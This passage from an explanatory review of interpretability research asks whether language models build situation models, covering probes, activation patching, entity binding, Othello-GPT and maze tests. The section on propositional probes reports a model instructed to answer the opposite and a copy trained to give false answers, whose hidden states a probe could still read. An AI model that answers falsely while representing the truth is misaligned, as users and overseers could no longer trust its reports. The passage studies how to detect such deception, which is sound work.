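Denning and colleagues found clearer evidence in BERT's attention. A classifier using the weights of a single attention head reached 79%, and in most of the grammatical forms, this head directed more attention from the verb to the giver than to the receiver. BERT therefore computes something close to who did what, even if this has little influence on its overall representation of the sentence. The researchers could run this analysis only on BERT, whose attention runs in both directions. None of the four models was trained with human feedback, and all are small by current standards, so the results may not hold for today's chatbots.

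### A turtle test for hidden states

The test with the lawyer sentences resembles Bransford and colleagues' turtle experiment, in which people confused sentences that described the same scene, but it examines a lower level of representation. "The lawyer saved the author" and its passive version state the same proposition, SAVE (lawyer, author), so a system with only a textbase should treat them as alike. The models' preference for the reversed sentence shows the influence of surface form. Even a preference for the passive version would have shown only the influence of propositions, not whether the models represented the situation.

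In the turtle sentences, changing "them" to "it" always changes the proposition, but it changes the scene only when the turtles are beside the log. Researchers could record the hidden states at the end of all four sentences and measure the distance between the "them" and "it" versions, once for "on" and once for "beside". The distance should be smaller for "on" if the language model builds a situation model, but there is no clear reason for a difference if it represents only the text. The effect might be tiny, because the hidden states will also reflect the exact wording, which the language model needs to predict the next word.

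A probe would be more sensitive. Researchers could train one to detect whether one thing is below another, using only sentences that state this directly, such as "The fish swam beneath the log", and then test it on the turtle sentences with "them", which never state where the fish is relative to the log. The probe could not have learned the inference from its training sentences. If it classified the fish as below the log when the turtles were on the log, but not when they were beside it, the model had probably inferred the fish's position.

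## Changing internal activity to test what a model uses

Even if a probe detected in a model's hidden states that the fish is below the log, that would not show whether the model uses this information to answer a question. To test this, researchers change the hidden states while the model runs and see whether its output changes. Most use the interchange intervention, also called activation patching, which copies a hidden state from the model's run on one text into its run on another.

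### Copying a hidden state

Suppose Anna's box held a key and a coin. In text A she takes out the key and leaves the coin, and in text B she takes out the coin and leaves the key. Both texts end with "The box now contains the". An interchange intervention has four steps:

1. Run the model on text A and record the probabilities of "coin" and "key" as the next word.
2. Run it on text B and save the hidden states.
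3. Run it on text A again, but at one token and one layer, replace the hidden state with the one from the same place in text B.
4. Let the model continue from there, and record the two probabilities again.

If "key" becomes more likely, the copied state carried information about how the texts differ, and the model used it. Li and colleagues used much the same method on descriptions of beakers. The result is informative only if we copy a small part of the model's activity. If we replaced the hidden states at every token in a layer, the model would give text B's answer, because no information from text A would reach the later layers.

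The odds ratio measures the size of the effect:

E = [P(coin) / P(key) before the copy] / [P(coin) / P(key) after the copy]

If the model gives "coin" a probability of 0.60 and "key" 0.20 before the copy, the first ratio is 3. If the copy changes them to 0.30 and 0.60, the second ratio is 0.5, so E is 6 and its natural logarithm is about 1.79. A copy with no effect gives an E of 1 and a logarithm of 0. A negative logarithm means that the copy made the right answer more likely relative to the other answer. The measure can mislead when both probabilities are tiny. Probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0002 also have a ratio of 3, but small random changes in them can look like large effects.

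### Who wasn't available?

*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, by Takateru Yamakoshi and colleagues, applies this method to Winograd sentences. These come in pairs that differ in one word or phrase, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" is Paul, but replacing "successful" with "available" makes "he" refer to George. The grammar is the same in both, so a reader has to know something about phone calls to tell who "he" is.

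The researchers put a blank in place of the pronoun and compared the probabilities that masked models gave to the two names. They wrote four versions of 200 pairs:

| Version | Example | What identifies the person |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't successful / available | knowledge of phone calls |
| Context and grammar | They tried to call George but ___ weren't successful / wasn't available | either kind of clue |
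| Grammar only | They tried to call George but ___ weren't / wasn't (last word hidden) | a plural or singular verb |
| Synonyms | Paul tried to call George but he wasn't accessible / available | the answer is the same in both |

They concentrated on the largest version of ALBERT, a masked model from Google, because it did best of the open models. It chose the right name in both sentences of a pair only 31.5% of the time, compared with 25% for tossing a coin for each sentence. The other open models scored between 8.5% and 18.5%, worse than chance, because a model that prefers the same name in both sentences always gets one of them wrong. ALBERT did better on a weaker measure. Changing the word moved its preference in the right direction in 81.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When grammar alone was enough to identify the right name, it got both sentences right 88.5% of the time.

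The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got both sentences right for 51% of the pairs, and for 67.3% when it wrote out its reasoning. The human figure was 94.1%, but no participant saw both sentences of a pair, so that figure combines answers from different people.

The researchers then copied hidden states between the two sentences of each pair, using the 58 pairs that ALBERT got right in both the context and grammar-only versions. Copying the state of the word that differed, such as "successful", had a large effect in the early layers, and this effect began to fade around layer 9 of 12. Copying began to have an effect at layer 6 for the blank, layer 7 for the other words in the sentence, and layer 9 for the two names. The information therefore seems to stay at the word that differs until the middle layers and then spread through the sentence.

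In the grammar-only version, the blank became the most important position from about layer 7, as if it took the information almost directly from the verb. Copying states between synonyms had no significant effect, so changing a word was not enough by itself to cause the earlier effects.

Of ALBERT's 64 attention heads, 23 had a significant effect somewhere. Some moved information from the word that differed to places such as the comma, and others moved it on to the two names. In the last layer, one head directed attention from the blank to one of the names. Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest that the longer route may involve building a rudimentary situation model.

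That name seems too strong for what they found. The experiment traced the route by which one word affects a choice between two names, but it didn't show what the hidden states along that route represent. In the phone call example, the two sentences describe almost the same situation. Paul fails to reach George in both, and only the person described by the last word differs. The researchers also doubt whether the circuit, the set of heads that carries out the task, is a genuine situation model. They point out that a model might learn that "tasty" goes with "pie" better than with "boat" and ignore the rest of the sentence. They checked for the simplest form of this shortcut by comparing the model's initial vectors for the words. Similarity between these vectors could account for only 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs that ALBERT got right, which makes it an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out more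 complicated associations.

Another of their pairs would allow a better test. In one sentence somebody pours water from a bottle into a cup until it is empty, and in the other until it is full. The bottle has no water left in the first case but may have some in the second. Researchers could copy the hidden state that changes what "it" refers to, then ask the model whether any water is left in the bottle. If that answer changed too, the state would carry more than what the pronoun refers to.

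### Tags that link a name to a fact

Interchange interventions have been more informative about binding. Suppose a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, a model has to link Bob with Thailand and not with France. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this by adding a kind of tag to each hidden state. They worked mainly with a LLaMA model of about 30 billion parameters, and their account can be written as four sums:

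h(Alice) = n(Alice) + b₁  h(France) = c(France) + d₁

h(Bob) = n(Bob) + b₂  h(Thailand) = c(Thailand) + d₂

The vectors *n* and *c* represent the name and the country. The binding vectors *b* and *d* are the tags, and a name goes with the country whose tag has the same number. The tags don't depend on which people or countries the text mentions.

To isolate the tags, the researchers subtracted the hidden states of first countries from those of second countries and averaged the differences over 500 samples. The countries varied at random, so they cancelled out, leaving d₂ − d₁. Adding this difference to the state for France and subtracting it from the state for Thailand should swap the tags, and the model should then place Alice in Bangkok. The researchers did the same for names. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text.

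| Tags that the researchers swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing because the two changes cancelled out when made together, as the account predicts. If they had merely damaged the hidden states, making both should have done more harm than making one. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

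The tags also work across tasks. With three people, where guessing gives about 33%, the model was right 88% of the time with tags from the same task, 80% with tags from a task about fruit, 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes and only 47% with tags from short biographies. Feng and Steinhardt found this mechanism in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested, but in one question-answering task the models used a different mechanism.

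### Finding what is in Box G

Binding vectors keep the pairs apart, but the model still has to retrieve the right one. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) traced how Llama-7B does this in a simplified version of the boxes task where nothing moves. In the example from the paper's conference slides, a book is in Box D, an apple is in Box G, a brain is in Box H and so on, and the model has to complete "Box G contains the".

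Three groups of attention heads do most of the work:

- At "G" in the final phrase, heads look back to the first "G" and pick up its position in the list.
- At the last word, other heads collect that position from the final "G".
- Also at the last word, a third group uses the position to find "apple" and copies it into the answer.

A fourth group supplies information to the heads that pick up the position, but its exact function is unclear. With only these four groups working, accuracy was 66%, the same as for the whole model, while random circuits scored close to zero.

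Goat-7B, a version of the same model with extra training on arithmetic, got 82% right. The original circuit got 73% in Goat-7B, so most of its ability came from the same heads. Copying the output of Goat-7B's object-fetching heads into Llama-7B raised Llama-7B to Goat-7B's level. Arithmetic training seems to have improved a lookup method the model already had. This may be why the gain is clearer here than in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, where objects moved between boxes and training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit.

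### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

The most detailed account of retrieval comes from Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, two characters each fill a container, and the question is what one of them believes a container holds. A story on this pattern might run:

*Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer. Then Carla fills a cup with coffee.*

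The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In a lookback, the model puts two copies of a tag in different places, one beside some useful information and one at a later word. Attention can then match the two copies and bring the information forward. In Llama 3 70B, the answer takes five steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the hidden states at "Carla" and "cup" carry tags that mark them as the second character and the second object. "Bob" and "bottle" carry the tags for first.
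2. In layers 33 to 38, the state at "coffee" holds copies of the tags for Carla and the cup, along with a tag of its own that marks it as the second drink. The state at "beer" holds the corresponding tags for first.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, and by layer 34 their tags have reached the last token.
4. Attention matches these with the tags at "coffee" and retrieves the tag for "second drink". The last token holds this tag, but not yet the word, up to about layer 52.
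5. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses the tag to find "coffee" and copies the word into the answer.

To test the last two steps, the researchers used a second text with the order reversed and new drinks. In this text, Carla fills the cup first, with tea, so the answer is "tea". They copied the hidden state at the last token from this text into the model's run on the original text. Copying it after layer 56 made the model output "tea", because the state already contained that word, but copying it in layers 34 to 52 made the model output "beer".

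This is strong evidence for a pointer. "Beer" is the wrong answer to both questions, and the second text doesn't mention it, so the copied state could not have made "beer" more likely by carrying the word itself. It must have carried something like "the first drink", which means tea in one story and beer in the other. The tests used 80 stories that the model had already answered correctly, so they show how it succeeds but not why it sometimes fails.

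The researchers also replaced the hidden states at the words for the two drinks with those from a text that told the same events in reverse order. Doing this in layers 33 to 38 made the model name the other drink, which supports the second step.

Probes alone could have been misleading about these tags. In *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, the blogger jackransome trained probes on two parts of the lookback mechanism. One set of probes found a clear geometric pattern, but changing the hidden states showed that this pattern had no causal role.

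So far the mechanism has little to do with beliefs, because asking what the cup contains would give the same answer as asking what Carla believes it contains. But when the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the correct answer is "unknown" if he can't see what Carla does and "coffee" if the story adds that he can.

Prakash and colleagues propose a further lookback for this, in which the sentence about who can see whom gets its own tag, and later tokens use that tag to retrieve information about Carla. In layers 10 to 23, copying only that sentence's states from a story in which the character could see changed the answer from "unknown". Copying only the states of the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those layers, neither set of states was enough alone, but copying both worked, as expected if the model has to match two copies of a tag. The researchers couldn't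 determine exactly what information the lookback retrieves, although the results fit a tag for Carla.

In these stories, Bob either knows what is in the cup or doesn't, but he never holds an outdated belief like David's that the wine is still in the garage. The team reports that the mechanism also appears in a separate set of belief stories, but they traced it in detail only for stories in which each character fills one container once.

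### Longer lists

Order tags work well when there are two people to tell apart. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested longer lists in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that order alone could not explain the answers.

In their main example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last token from the second text into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer. The new answer depends on what that state contains:

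| Mechanism | Content of the copied state | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | the name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

The reflexive mechanism helps with questions such as "Who loves tea?" The model can attend only to earlier words, so the state at "Tim" can't contain the word "tea", which comes later. The model therefore needs another way to get from "tea" to "Tim".

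A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie" itself, so the researchers replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", which doesn't appear in the first. Copying the state just before retrieval then no longer produced the second text's answer, because the first text had no "cod" for the pointer to refer to. Copying the state one layer later made the model answer "cod", because by then the state contained the word.

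With 20 pairs or groups in the list, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of a small Gemma 2 model in the middle. The model often chose something near the right position, and the other two mechanisms corrected this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formula for the score of item *i*:

score(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r]

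*p*, *l* and *r* are the items that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. The first term is a bell curve centred on *p*, and its width changes with the position. Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and the weights of the last two terms also depend on the position. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the Gemma model's probabilities, where 1 means identical. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 scored by giving every item the same probability.

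This is consistent with the results with Alice and Bob, which came from texts with two or three pairs. But the neat trace of Bob and Carla may not describe what happens in a story with twenty characters. When up to 10,000 tokens of filler separated the items, the lexical mechanism became weaker and the positional one less exact, especially for items early in the text.

### Reading out propositions

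If names and facts carry matching tags, a probe should recover which facts go together. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes such a probe for Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2. Each text gives two people's countries, jobs and favourite foods as six propositions, such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

Simple linear probes first find the names, countries, jobs and foods. The method then compares each fact with each name and links the fact to the name with the closest tag. To find the part of the hidden state that holds the tags, the researchers erased the difference between the two people's tags, so that the model could only guess who lived where. Then they worked out which small changes to a name and a country would together restore the right answer. The 50 most important of the 5,120 dimensions were enough.

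They developed the probes on sentences from simple templates and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They compared the probes with asking the model directly, then repeated both methods after adding the instruction "Always answer the opposite." The table shows how often each method recovered all six propositions with no errors.

| Method | Templates | Stories | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
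| Asking the model | 100% | 93% | 40% |
| Probe | 97% | 55% | 26% |
| Asking, with the added instruction | 7% | 4% | 6% |
| Probe, with the added instruction | 98% | 55% | 24% |

The instruction ruined the model's answers but hardly affected the probe. The researchers conclude that models often represent a text faithfully even when their answers don't match it. That is a fair reading of the hidden states, although the wrong answers here also followed the instruction. A more worrying case was a copy of the model that they had trained to give false answers about Spanish texts. Asking it questions recovered none of the propositions, but the probe's set still overlapped with the true set by 68% on average (the propositions in both sets as a share of those in either).

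The probe depends on the two-person format. With three people, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third. The text also states every proposition in the test, so recovering that Carol lives in Italy is evidence for a textbase, although Feng and colleagues describe what they recover as a model of the world. Evidence for a situation model would require recovering a proposition that follows from the stated ones but does not appear in the text.

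### Are the tags a textbase or a situation model?

A pointer to "the second drink" gives a place in the text, like a page number, rather than a proposition. But the tags also link Carla, the cup and the coffee, which are the parts of a proposition such as FILL (Carla, cup, coffee). These links partly persist when the wording or even the language changes, so the model represents more than surface form. The binding experiments provide less evidence about how it represents the relation between the parts, for example whether Carla filled the cup or emptied it.

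The tags follow the order of the text. If the story had mentioned Carla first, she and Bob would have swapped tags, although nothing about the restaurant would have changed. This is only a weak argument against calling the representation a situation model, because any system that represents two people needs some way to keep them apart, and order of mention is a convenient one. In Zwaan and Radvansky's account, readers also set up a mental token for each person and attach properties to it. A tag could serve as the label for such a token, and Feng and colleagues found that different expressions for the same person shared a tag.

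A better test would change the situation and check what happens to the links. If Carla empties Bob's bottle of beer into the sink while he is away, a textbase would keep the link between the bottle and the beer and add a proposition about the sink. A situation model would represent the bottle as empty and Bob as still believing that it holds beer. The experiments on tags don't include a change like this, though *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* examines operations of this kind. Until a test shows that the links change with the situation, the mechanism looks more like an efficient way to search a textbase.

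### When an intervention misleads

All these conclusions depend on interventions that can mislead. If two attention heads carry the same information, changing one may have no effect because the other compensates. If two heads work only in combination, changing either may have the full effect, so each seems solely responsible. Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and testing every combination of heads would take far too long.

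Copying only part of a hidden state creates a less obvious problem. Researchers often do this to separate one kind of information from the rest, and they may use training to find the part whose copy changes the answer most effectively. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can find a part that the model doesn't normally use. Copying along a single direction *v*, a vector of length 1, from text A to text B gives:

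new state = h(B) + (v·h(A) − v·h(B)) v

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, (2, 0) for text A and (0, 0) for text B, and the later layers use only the second number. Copying the whole state from A into B gives (2, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged, because only the first number differs. Copying only the part along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, gives (1, 1). The second number is now 1, which it was in neither text, and the answer changes. This can wrongly suggest that the model keeps the difference between the texts along the diagonal, when the answer changed only because the copy carried a difference in the first number over to the second.

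Makelov and colleagues found a real case of the illusion in a task where a model must work out which of two people receives something. A trained direction in one layer seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed very little. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) notes that Wu and colleagues dispute that interpretation. Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method. They also found a direction that did encode the positions, and confirmed it with further experiments. They argue that the states passed from layer to layer are less prone to the illusion than the activity inside a layer's small network.

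Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest a simple check, comparing the effect of a part with the effect of the whole state. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the example with two numbers, copying along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, gives (1, −1), which moves the answer just as far in the opposite direction. The two effects add up to zero, which matches the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect.

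Such excesses are common. On one benchmark, directions found by distributed alignment search, a popular training method, typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the method to match the effect of changing the whole input instead of rewarding it for larger effects.

Some of the evidence on binding meets this standard better than the rest. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied whole hidden states at the last token. Prakash and colleagues got the same pattern whether they copied whole states or trained parts of them, so the switch from "coffee" to "beer" doesn't depend on a trained part. The evidence from propositional probes is more open to doubt, because the researchers chose the 50 dimensions for their effect on the model's answers. But they also tried 50 dimensions from distributed alignment search. Those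 could swap the first two people's facts but not the second and third people's, and a probe that used them never recovered all six propositions from a template text. The dimensions that the researchers chose passed both tests, which would be surprising if they had merely found an effective way to change the answer.

A related objection is that researchers can have too much freedom in matching a hypothesis to a network. To claim that a model follows certain steps, they have to say which hidden states correspond to which step. If they can use any mathematical function to make that match, the function may carry out the steps itself, just as a powerful probe can work out the contents of a beaker. Even allowing only linear functions may not be strict enough. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a warning by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that a linear match can sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy,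 and may have learned the task itself.

Researchers can reduce this risk by fixing the match on one kind of text and testing it on another. For example, they could find the tags in stories where each person fills one container, then use the same locations, without further training, in a story where Carla empties Bob's bottle. Changing the link between the bottle and its contents should change whether the model predicts that Bob can pour himself a beer.

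## Games, routes and mazes where the true state is known

A short program can work out the position in a board game from the list of moves, whereas readers can reasonably disagree about what is true in a story. Researchers can therefore check a model's internal state against every square after every move, and can also test positions that no game could reach. A list of moves contains no ordinary words, so a model can't rely on what it has learned about everyday objects such as keys and pockets.

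### A board that no move describes

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, with four discs already in the centre. Each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A written move such as "C5" gives only the square of the new disc. The rest of the position is implied by the moves but not stated, like the empty box in Anna's story.

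Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. They gave it no information about the rules or the board, and its 60 tokens, one for each playable square, started as unrelated vectors. In new games, its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every game that began with one of the opening moves from the training data.

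Those figures count only the model's most probable move. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gave to illegal moves and found that it rose during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, but probes with one hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%. The hidden-layer probes misclassified about a quarter of squares when trained on a network with random weights, so their low error on the trained network did not come from the probes alone.

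Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes failed because of their labels. Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. If the value along one direction in the hidden state is 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, a black disc has the value 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's, so a linear probe can't read "black" from it. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6%. A low probe score can therefore mean that the probe's labels don't match how the model represents the state.

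Many squares are easy to get right because their discs never change colour, just as many of the beakers were easy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probe with a baseline board on which no disc ever changes colour. The linear probe's accuracy was 0.99, which closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. This is much stronger evidence than the result from the beaker probe, which mostly got only the easy cases right.

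### Playing to an altered board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses its internal board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the hidden states at the latest move until the probe classified one chosen disc as a different colour. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every illegal move and every missing legal one as an error. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. On positions that legal play can't produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have contained those positions, so the model must have applied something like the rules to the edited board.

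Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a vector to the hidden states. Changing a disc's colour this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and removing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

These edits are better evidence than the beaker edits because changing one fact changes the model's predictions in the way the rules require, including for other squares.

The model seems to use more than one method to find legal moves, rather than relying only on its internal board. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. A move to an empty square is more likely to be legal late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the board still worked in endgames, with an average of 0.112 errors, which suggests that the model still uses it.

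### Valid turns on an impossible map

Legal predictions alone are poor evidence that a model represents the state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes an illegal move only when it picks a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs and every combination of heights is equally likely, the chance that no column is full, and so every move is legal, is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%.

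Two positions can allow the same next moves and differ only in what is possible several moves later. Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer sequences in two ways:

- **Compression.** If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction.** If two sequences lead to different states, the model should allow some continuations after one that it rules out after the other, and they should be the right ones.

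They applied both tests to transformers trained on directions through Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "east". Values in the last two columns of the table range from 0 to 1. The distinction score is the share of true differences that the model recognised.

| Training routes | Next turn valid | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction |
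|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with varying traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three models did well on the usual measures of whether a model tracks its location, and the first found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys. But the compression scores show that the models often treated the same intersection differently depending on how they had reached it.

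The compression test is very strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes, and a single disagreement meant the pair failed. If the continuations averaged 50 turns and disagreements occurred at random, one disagreement in roughly 2,000 turns would fail half the pairs. The score of 0.50 could therefore come from a nearly correct map.

Two further experiments make it unlikely that the model's mistakes were just occasional slips. The researchers reconstructed a street map from 6,400 routes produced by the model trained on random walks, adding a false street only when a route required one. The map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. When the researchers put errors into correct routes at the same rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

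They also forced detours by replacing some of the models' turns with other valid ones. When 10% of turns were detours, the shortest-path model completed only 8% of its journeys without an invalid turn, while the random-walk model completed all of its journeys. The random-walk model still completed 74% when three-quarters of turns were detours, so its map was evidently useful despite its faults.

Othello-GPT did very well on the same tests, with a compression score of 0.98. A version that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained on championship games scored 0.00, even though a probe could read about 91% of its squares. Replacing 10% of moves with other legal ones left 97% of the first version's games valid but only 5% of the championship version's. The championship data were also far smaller, at about 140,000 games, so it is hard to separate the effects of strategic play and the amount of data.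 For the Manhattan routes, variety seems to have mattered more than quantity, since the routes with varying traffic outnumbered the plain shortest paths by about ten to one but did not produce a more coherent map.

In one experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave language models ordinary sentences about where three people were sitting, such as that one person was two seats away from another. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. They then wrote pairs of descriptions that allowed the same seating arrangements, and asked whether further statements could be true. GPT-4 gave consistent answers for 21% of the pairs, and the best model, Qwen 1.5 110B, for 53%. A pair failed if the model's answers differed on any of five statements, so GPT-4's answers may have matched on about 73% of individual statements. Even so, this is direct evidence that different wordings of the same situation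 led these 2024 models to different conclusions.

### Orbits without gravity

In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different and physically meaningless formula for each of five samples, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from the answers of a simple predictor that had the true masses and positions.

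Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the model's design. It had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated vector for each, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. They used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training examples. Their transformer then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits. When they also restricted its attention to the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces.

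The missing forces matter less for situation models than the incoherent street map does, because a system that fits ellipses still represents where the planets are and where they will be, even if it doesn't represent why. The effect of restricting attention is still relevant to text, because a model that can look back at the whole history may have less need to summarise it in a compact state.

In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello. They gave each position a random label, trained models on 100 examples and checked how the models labelled other positions. The models tended to give different boards the same label if the boards allowed the same next moves. They may rely most on the parts of the board that matter for the next prediction, as the planning models described earlier did. But they kept some broader information, since pretraining on moves raised a transformer's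 accuracy from 75% to 96% at judging which colour had more discs.

### The same maze in two formats

General-purpose language models have to build a new map from each description. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four of them 50 mazes of each size and asked for the shortest path. One format listed the pairs of connected cells, and the other was a grid of characters with "#" for walls. The table shows the percentage of correct paths when the models were told to reason step by step first.

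| Model and format | 5×5 | 6×6 | 7×7 | 8×8 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, list | 86 | 78 | 80 | 52 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, grid | 34 | 28 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, list | 78 | 74 | 60 | 26 | 24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, grid | 26 | 34 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat, list | 74 | 68 | 40 | 28 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-Chat, grid | 30 | 26 | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini, list | 30 | 28 | 24 | 14 | 8 |
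| GPT-5-mini, grid | 32 | 28 | 16 | 18 | 12 |

The researchers conclude that the models lack a robust spatial model and depend on the format. A model that reliably turned both texts into the same map should do about equally well with either. But the difference could arise while the model is reading the maze, before it has a map to use. The experiment with pictures of a four-step procedure showed that people also build different representations from different presentations.

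The grid scores are suspicious as well, because Gemini and GPT-5-mini scored nearly the same at each size and reasoning made little difference to either. The researchers counted a path as correct only if it exactly matched their own, although the mazes often had several routes. They applied the same rule to the lists, so it can't explain the whole gap between list and grid scores, but something about the grids, such as how the models numbered the cells, may have limited the scores.

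High scores on the lists don't show that a model has a spatial map either. When Gemini answered questions about distances in these mazes, it wrote out a systematic search through the connected cells. The same search would work on a list of people who know each other, which has no spatial layout. Without the instruction to reason first, Gemini solved 8% of the smallest mazes from lists, compared with 34% from grids.

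### Rooms described in words

*SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026) tested models on text closer to ordinary prose. People wrote descriptions of photographs of bedrooms, kitchens and other rooms, and models answered 485 questions about the descriptions. Most of the models had 7 to 12 billion parameters. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, with 80.6% overall. It scored 88.7% on descriptions that used fixed directions such as north, but 58.7% on those that used directions relative to an observer or object.

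Jiang and colleagues conclude that models have great trouble changing perspective. For example, when a person lies on their back with their head to the north, their left side is to the east, but models tend to place it to the west, which is on the left of a map. The models seem to be associating words rather than modeling the body's position.

The scores support a narrower conclusion. The set with relative directions had only 46 questions, and none asked the model to change perspective. The other descriptions had 117 questions that did, and DeepSeek-V3.2 got 86.3% of them right, better than its overall score. It was clearly weakest on simple relations in the relative-direction set, where it got 12 of 28 questions right. The general claim fits smaller models better, since they did much worse on changes of perspective.

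### From moves to prose

Othello-GPT shows that a transformer trained only to predict the next token can learn to represent a state that its training text never describes. This weakens the argument that prediction from text can produce only a text representation. The result doesn't depend on one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves and found that all seven learned the board layout.

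But tracking the state is unusually useful for predicting Othello moves. Every game uses the same 64 squares and the same rules, and the position determines which moves are legal. Each story has different people and objects, and most of its words would be equally likely whether or not Anna's box was empty. A model trained to predict prose might therefore learn to track where people are, since that affects much of what they do next, but gain far less from representing the inside of a closed box.

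## Whether models update the situation while reading or work it out when asked

If a language model gains little from representing the inside of a closed box, it could leave the sentences about Anna's key uncombined until somebody asks what is in the box (on-demand assembly). Alternatively, it could revise a stored state as it reads each sentence (incremental updating), so that soon after "Anna took the key out", some hidden state would represent the box as empty. Both methods can give the same answer. Minimalists suspect that human readers often wait for the question too.

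### Probing seven boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, by Zilu Tang, Qiao Zhao and colleagues (2026), looks for both methods in the boxes task. Each text ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". The researchers mainly studied Code Llama 13B and repeated much of the analysis on Llama 3.1 70B.

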